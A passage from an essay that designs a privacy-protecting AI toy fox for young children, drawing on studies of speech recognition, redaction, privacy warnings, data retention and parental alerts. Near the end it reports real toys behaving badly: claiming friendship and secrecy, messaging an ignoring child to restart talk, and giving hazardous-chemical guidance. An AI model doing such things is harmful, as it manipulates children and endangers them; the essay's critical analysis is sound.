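The extra training cut the tiny model's error rate from 28% to 15.9%, lower than the 17.6% of one of the largest Whisper models without that training. The tiny model transcribes speech faster than a child talks, but after speaking for nine seconds, a child would still wait three and a half seconds before the fox could start working out a reply. Hello Barbie shortened this delay by guessing at words while the child was still talking, and the fox could do the same. Heat is a harder problem, because the model called "small" made the computer so hot that it had to slow down, and a plush toy would trap more heat and have nowhere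 obvious for a fan.

The fox's youngest users are also harder to understand than the children in this test. According to *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025), an older system got 57.8% of words wrong with children aged three to five in preschool classrooms. A newer one, which first works out who is speaking and then uses Whisper, got 18% wrong on a different set of recordings. It isn't clear that a chip cheap enough for a toy could match the newer result. *Edge Phoneme Recognition for Children's Speech through Age-Aware Training* (2026) describes a small model that recognises individual speech sounds offline, but reports difficulty running larger, more accurate models offline.

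Even if the fox gets only one word in six wrong, it will sometimes answer things the child didn't say. That makes the toy somewhat less fun, and the mistake could matter more if the word it misses is "sad".

The text still has to reach a language model. OpenToys, an open-source project, keeps this step at home by running both the speech recogniser and the language model on the family's Mac, which the toy connects to over the home Wi-Fi. The toy can talk only while the Mac is running the software, and the project warns that its models can give incorrect or misleading answers. Few families would accept these conditions for a stuffed animal, so the fox will transcribe speech itself and send the text to a larger model elsewhere.

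### Removing names and places

The fox can replace "Maya" with a label such as "NAME1" before it sends the text, then put the real name back when the reply arrives. The language model can then write a story about Maya without receiving her name. A separate label for each person keeps Maya and her brother distinct in the story.

In *Privacy-Preserving Edge Speech Understanding with Tiny Foundation Models*, Benazir and Lin (2025) built a version of this idea for devices that send sound to a server. A tiny Whisper model on the device makes a rough transcript with the time of each word. Another small program picks out likely names, places, dates and times, and the device covers them with white noise before sending the recording. When they used silence instead, the server's model tended to stop early or invent words. The server transcribes the rest, and the device fills the gaps with its own guesses.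 The rough transcript can be poor as long as it gets the timing of the names right.

The prototype hid about 83% of these details and needed less than 100 megabytes of memory. If a child mentions ten names in an afternoon, one or two would still get through on average, and a single surname might be enough to identify the family. The prototype would probably miss more details in a four-year-old's unclear speech. It also doesn't disguise the speaker's voice, but the fox avoids that problem by sending only text.

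A sentence such as "my dad lost his job" would still get through, and an account or serial number sent with it could identify the family. The fox could instead send a new random number with each conversation, so that the model's supplier cannot link what the child said about the father on Monday to a question about sharks on Friday.

### Checking a message before it goes

Software for adults can point out personal information and let users decide what to remove. *Rescriber* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a browser extension that highlights personal details in a message to ChatGPT before the user sends it. The user can replace a detail with a label or make it vaguer, such as by changing a street address to "near Central Park". The extension puts the original details back when it displays the answer.

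The team compared a version using Llama3-8B, a model small enough to run on a good home computer, with one using the much larger GPT-4o. On 240 sample texts, the small model found 63% of the personal details on average and GPT-4o found 88%. But using GPT-4o partly defeats the purpose, because OpenAI receives the unedited message, including the personal details that are meant to be removed. The small model took an average of 3.4 seconds to check a message on a Mac with 24 gigabytes of memory, far more memory than a toy is likely to have.

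Twelve ChatGPT users who already worried about privacy then tried both versions. In 84% of attempts, they removed details and still got an answer that satisfied them. GPT-4o, which had also written the answers, rated them about as good as its answers to the original messages, except when the task was to analyse a table that was now full of labels. Users removed about eight details per successful attempt with GPT-4o and four with the small model. But their ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly, which suggests that people have trouble noticing what a privacy tool has missed.

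*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) reports a similar result from a later experiment. Ten computer science students used an imitation of ChatGPT for tasks such as summarising emails and searching a lease. The documents contained invented personal details, and the researchers did not tell the students that the study was about privacy. In the first session, eight students shared most of the details without showing any sign of considering privacy. One held some back at first and then stopped bothering, and one hardly used the chatbot.

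In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send names, contact details, birth dates or Social Security numbers. Three students disguised everything it flagged, five disguised some of it, and one sent it all unchanged. The tenth again barely used the chatbot. The students mostly kept details they thought the chatbot needed for the task, and some said they removed the rest because the panel made it easy. Four also began deleting details by hand before pressing send.

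The researchers had designed the panel to ignore health and financial information. Only one student looked for details it might have missed. Four others noticed some, such as a bank account number, or suspected they were there, but did nothing. A warning that catches only some sensitive details may therefore make people feel that the rest are safe. The study was small, every student used the panel second, and the data belonged to no real person, so it cannot show how much a panel would reduce disclosure in ordinary use. It does show that a well-timed warning can change what computer science students do, at least while a researcher is recording them.

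### Notices for a child who cannot read

Both tools depend on a pause between writing a message and sending it, which a child talking to the fox doesn't have. The fox could read the warning aloud, but remembering a robot's explanations made no clear difference in Zwart's experiment. The students also had to judge whether a birth date mattered for the task. Some found this hard, so it's unreasonable to expect it of a small child.

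A child can understand simpler things, such as whether the fox is listening. The paw button helps because the child has to press it to turn on the microphone. The fox's eyes could also close whenever the microphone has no power. This would use an anthropomorphic cue to inform children instead of drawing more out of them, though none of the studies here tested such a signal. Children still wouldn't learn from it where their words go. The fox should perhaps say, "Grown-ups can find out what you tell me," if that is true, but the designers shouldn't count on it to make a child careful.

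### Deleting the audio

The fox can delete a recording from its memory once it has transcribed it. Dutta and colleagues recommend this for children's products, and it would make voice cloning much harder because there would be no stored recordings to steal. A recording can also reveal things the words do not. *ChildVox* (2026), a set of tests for software that analyses children's voices, warns that modelling their speech can expose sensitive information, and its licence bars surveillance and diagnostic uses.

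If the company instead uploads the audio and sells 10,000 foxes that each record for 20 minutes a day, it collects 3,333 hours of recordings daily.

| Rule for audio | Held for all 10,000 toys | Held for each child |
|---|---|---|
| Keep for a year | About 1.22 million hours | 122 hours |
| Delete after 30 days | 100,000 hours | 10 hours |
| Delete after transcription | None | None |

The 30-day rule reduces the store by more than nine tenths, but it does much less to protect the child's voice. A scammer may need only three seconds of audio to copy a voice and would still find ten hours. An intruder who went unnoticed for a year could also copy each recording before it expired and collect all 1.22 million hours. A shorter limit mainly reduces how many old conversations a thief can take in a single break-in.

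Deleting the recordings after transcription still leaves the text. If the child and the fox together say 100 words a minute, the 10,000 toys would produce about 7.3 billion words in a year. As plain text, these would take up around 44 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick. The text is also much easier to search than the audio, so it needs its own limit.

If a company deletes recordings immediately, nobody can check what a child really said when a transcript looks alarming, and the company loses material for improving its speech recogniser. Amazon cited improving its speech recognition as a reason for keeping children's recordings indefinitely. But Dutta and colleagues achieved their large improvement with about 144 hours of children's speech, which 10,000 toy foxes would record in roughly an hour. A company could pay a few hundred families to record their children and still delete everyone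 else's recordings immediately. It would probably need more than 144 hours to cover different ages and accents, but far fewer than a million.

### What the toy remembers

A toy's language model needs some of the recent conversation to keep track of a story. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) describes a prototype that sends its model the 12 most recent messages and a summary of what came before. (The prototype is called ToyTalk but is unrelated to the company behind Hello Barbie.) The prototype runs a small language model on a server the project controls, so no outside AI company has to receive the text. However, it relies on the web browser for speech recognition, and some browsers have sent the audio to an outside server to transcribe it.

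The fox could keep only the last 12 messages, without the summary, which may preserve a secret long after the original words are deleted. It would then erase everything after half an hour without use. The fox could not bring up last month's family quarrel, and a thief could not find a record of it. But with no record that a child's grandmother had died, the fox might ask the child to draw her a card, the kind of mistake Hello Barbie's writers wanted to avoid.

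A compromise is to store a short list of facts, such as a favourite animal and any subjects to avoid, on a chip inside the fox. A parent would enter these during set-up, and the fox would add nothing from conversations. The fox would check the language model's replies against the list on the device, without sending the list to the model. Someone who bought the fox second-hand could still read the chip, so the data should be encrypted and easy to wipe.

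Many parents might prefer a toy that collects less data. In the Common Sense Media poll, 42% wanted AI toys to save no data, and 19% would accept storage only on the device. Another 27% were comfortable with saved data if they could view and delete it.

A child may also become less attached to a toy that remembers less. Common Sense Media says these toys create emotional bonds partly by remembering earlier conversations and frequently using the child's name. A company that sells subscriptions may not want to give up these features.

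### A toy that asks for less

The measures so far limit what happens to a child's words after they are spoken, but designers can also influence what the child says. In the trial by Zhan and colleagues, chatbots that asked for personal details collected many, while the ordinary chatbot seldom asked and collected almost nothing. The fox should therefore ask "What should the dragon do next?" and avoid "Who lives in your house?" This is probably the cheapest protection available, because it needs no new hardware and leaves the company no answers to secure.

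Children will volunteer details anyway. If a girl says that her brother wets the bed, the fox can say "Thanks for telling me" and go back to the dragon. It should not repeat the detail, because the files that Miko left online showed that a toy's replies can reveal what a child said. It should also not ask a follow-up question, though a language model built to keep conversations going will tend to ask one.

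An instruction to the model cannot guarantee this. In PIRG's latest tests, the safety filters of two toys became less reliable as conversations continued, according to Daily Voice. An instruction to avoid personal questions could become less reliable in the same way. A separate program should check each reply before the fox speaks it, and starting a new conversation after each story would keep conversations short. The checker will still miss some questions, such as personal ones inside a story ("Does the dragon's daddy shout, like yours?").

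The fox could also have fewer humanlike cues. The experiments give only weak evidence that removing a face would reduce disclosure, so it can keep its eyes and ears. Claims of friendship and secrecy are easier to give up. Gadget Review's *AI Toys Are Teaching Kids About Sex and Chinese Politics* reports that Miko 3 told children "your thoughts and feelings are safe with me". Bondu told a Common Sense Media tester, "I'm real as your friend." When a tester using an account for a six-year-old ignored Bondu, it sent several messages to restart the conversation. If the fox stayed quiet when ignored and average use fell from 20 minutes a day to 15, the company would receive a quarter less speech.

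This restraint could make the fox duller. Children like talking about themselves, and a toy that shows no interest in a new baby sister may seem rude. Children may also learn language by describing their own lives. The Cambridge researchers thought AI toys could support language development, but nobody seems to have tested whether that requires personal questions. Children can also practise many words by talking about dragons, so the restraint probably reduces learning only slightly, though it may reduce the toy's warmth more.

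A toy needs to respond more carefully to feelings than to family facts. Gabbo's cheerful reply to "I'm sad" didn't prompt the child to say more about the sadness, but it was still poor design. The fox could answer, "I'm sorry you're sad. A grown-up you trust could give you a hug." That reply acknowledges the child and suggests somebody who can help, without asking why the child is sad.

### Who can read the transcript

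Parents may reasonably want a transcript because they worry about what the toy says to their child, or about what the child won't tell them. But if parents can open the transcript on a company's website, employees may be able to read it too, and at Bondu anyone with a Google account could. The Hello Barbie interviews also showed that children may not want their parents to listen.

The fox could encrypt the transcript and send it to the parent's phone, with a key that only the phone and the toy hold. The company's servers would pass the transcript on without keeping a readable copy. This would protect stored conversations but not live ones, because the language model needs readable text in order to reply. The model's supplier would have to promise to delete that text, and the family could not check whether it did. A parent who lost the phone would lose the transcripts, and the company could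 not consult them if someone complained that the fox had said something dangerous. The company could still find many such faults by testing the fox with adults, as Common Sense Media did.

Today's toys keep everything, but they still don't detect danger reliably. Common Sense Media found that alerts about risky conversations, which were supposed to be immediate, arrived late, and that the transcripts parents saw were missing words. When a tester using an eight-year-old's account made several statements about self-harm, Bondu responded appropriately and flagged the conversation for parents. But in the next exchange, it gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals and flagged nothing. When testers said they were hurt or scared, some toys suggested talking to a trusted adult, but others responded as if it were a game.

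A toy can alert parents without storing a transcript. A program inside the fox could check each sentence for signs of danger, send the parent's phone a short message such as "Please check on Maya", and then delete the words. If each child says 100 things a day and the program raises a false alarm once in 10,000, each family would get a false alarm about every 100 days. Most parents could tolerate that, though a program small enough for a toy might do much worse, especially when the speech recogniser gets one word in six wrong. The program would also miss a child who hints at something over several weeks, because it keeps no record of what the child said before.

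For most families with children of this age, an alert without a transcript seems the better choice. A parent with a specific worry could turn on transcripts for a week, as long as the fox tells the child that it is sharing what they say.

The arrangement fails a child whose parent is abusive, because the parent could learn from an alert that the child has spoken. If the alerts went to the company or the police instead, 10,000 foxes would produce 100 false reports a day at the same false alarm rate. When a child says that somebody at home is hurting them, the fox can at least withhold the alert and suggest telling a teacher or another adult outside the home. But it would have to recognise what the child meant, and a four-year-old may have no such adult to tell until the next day at school.
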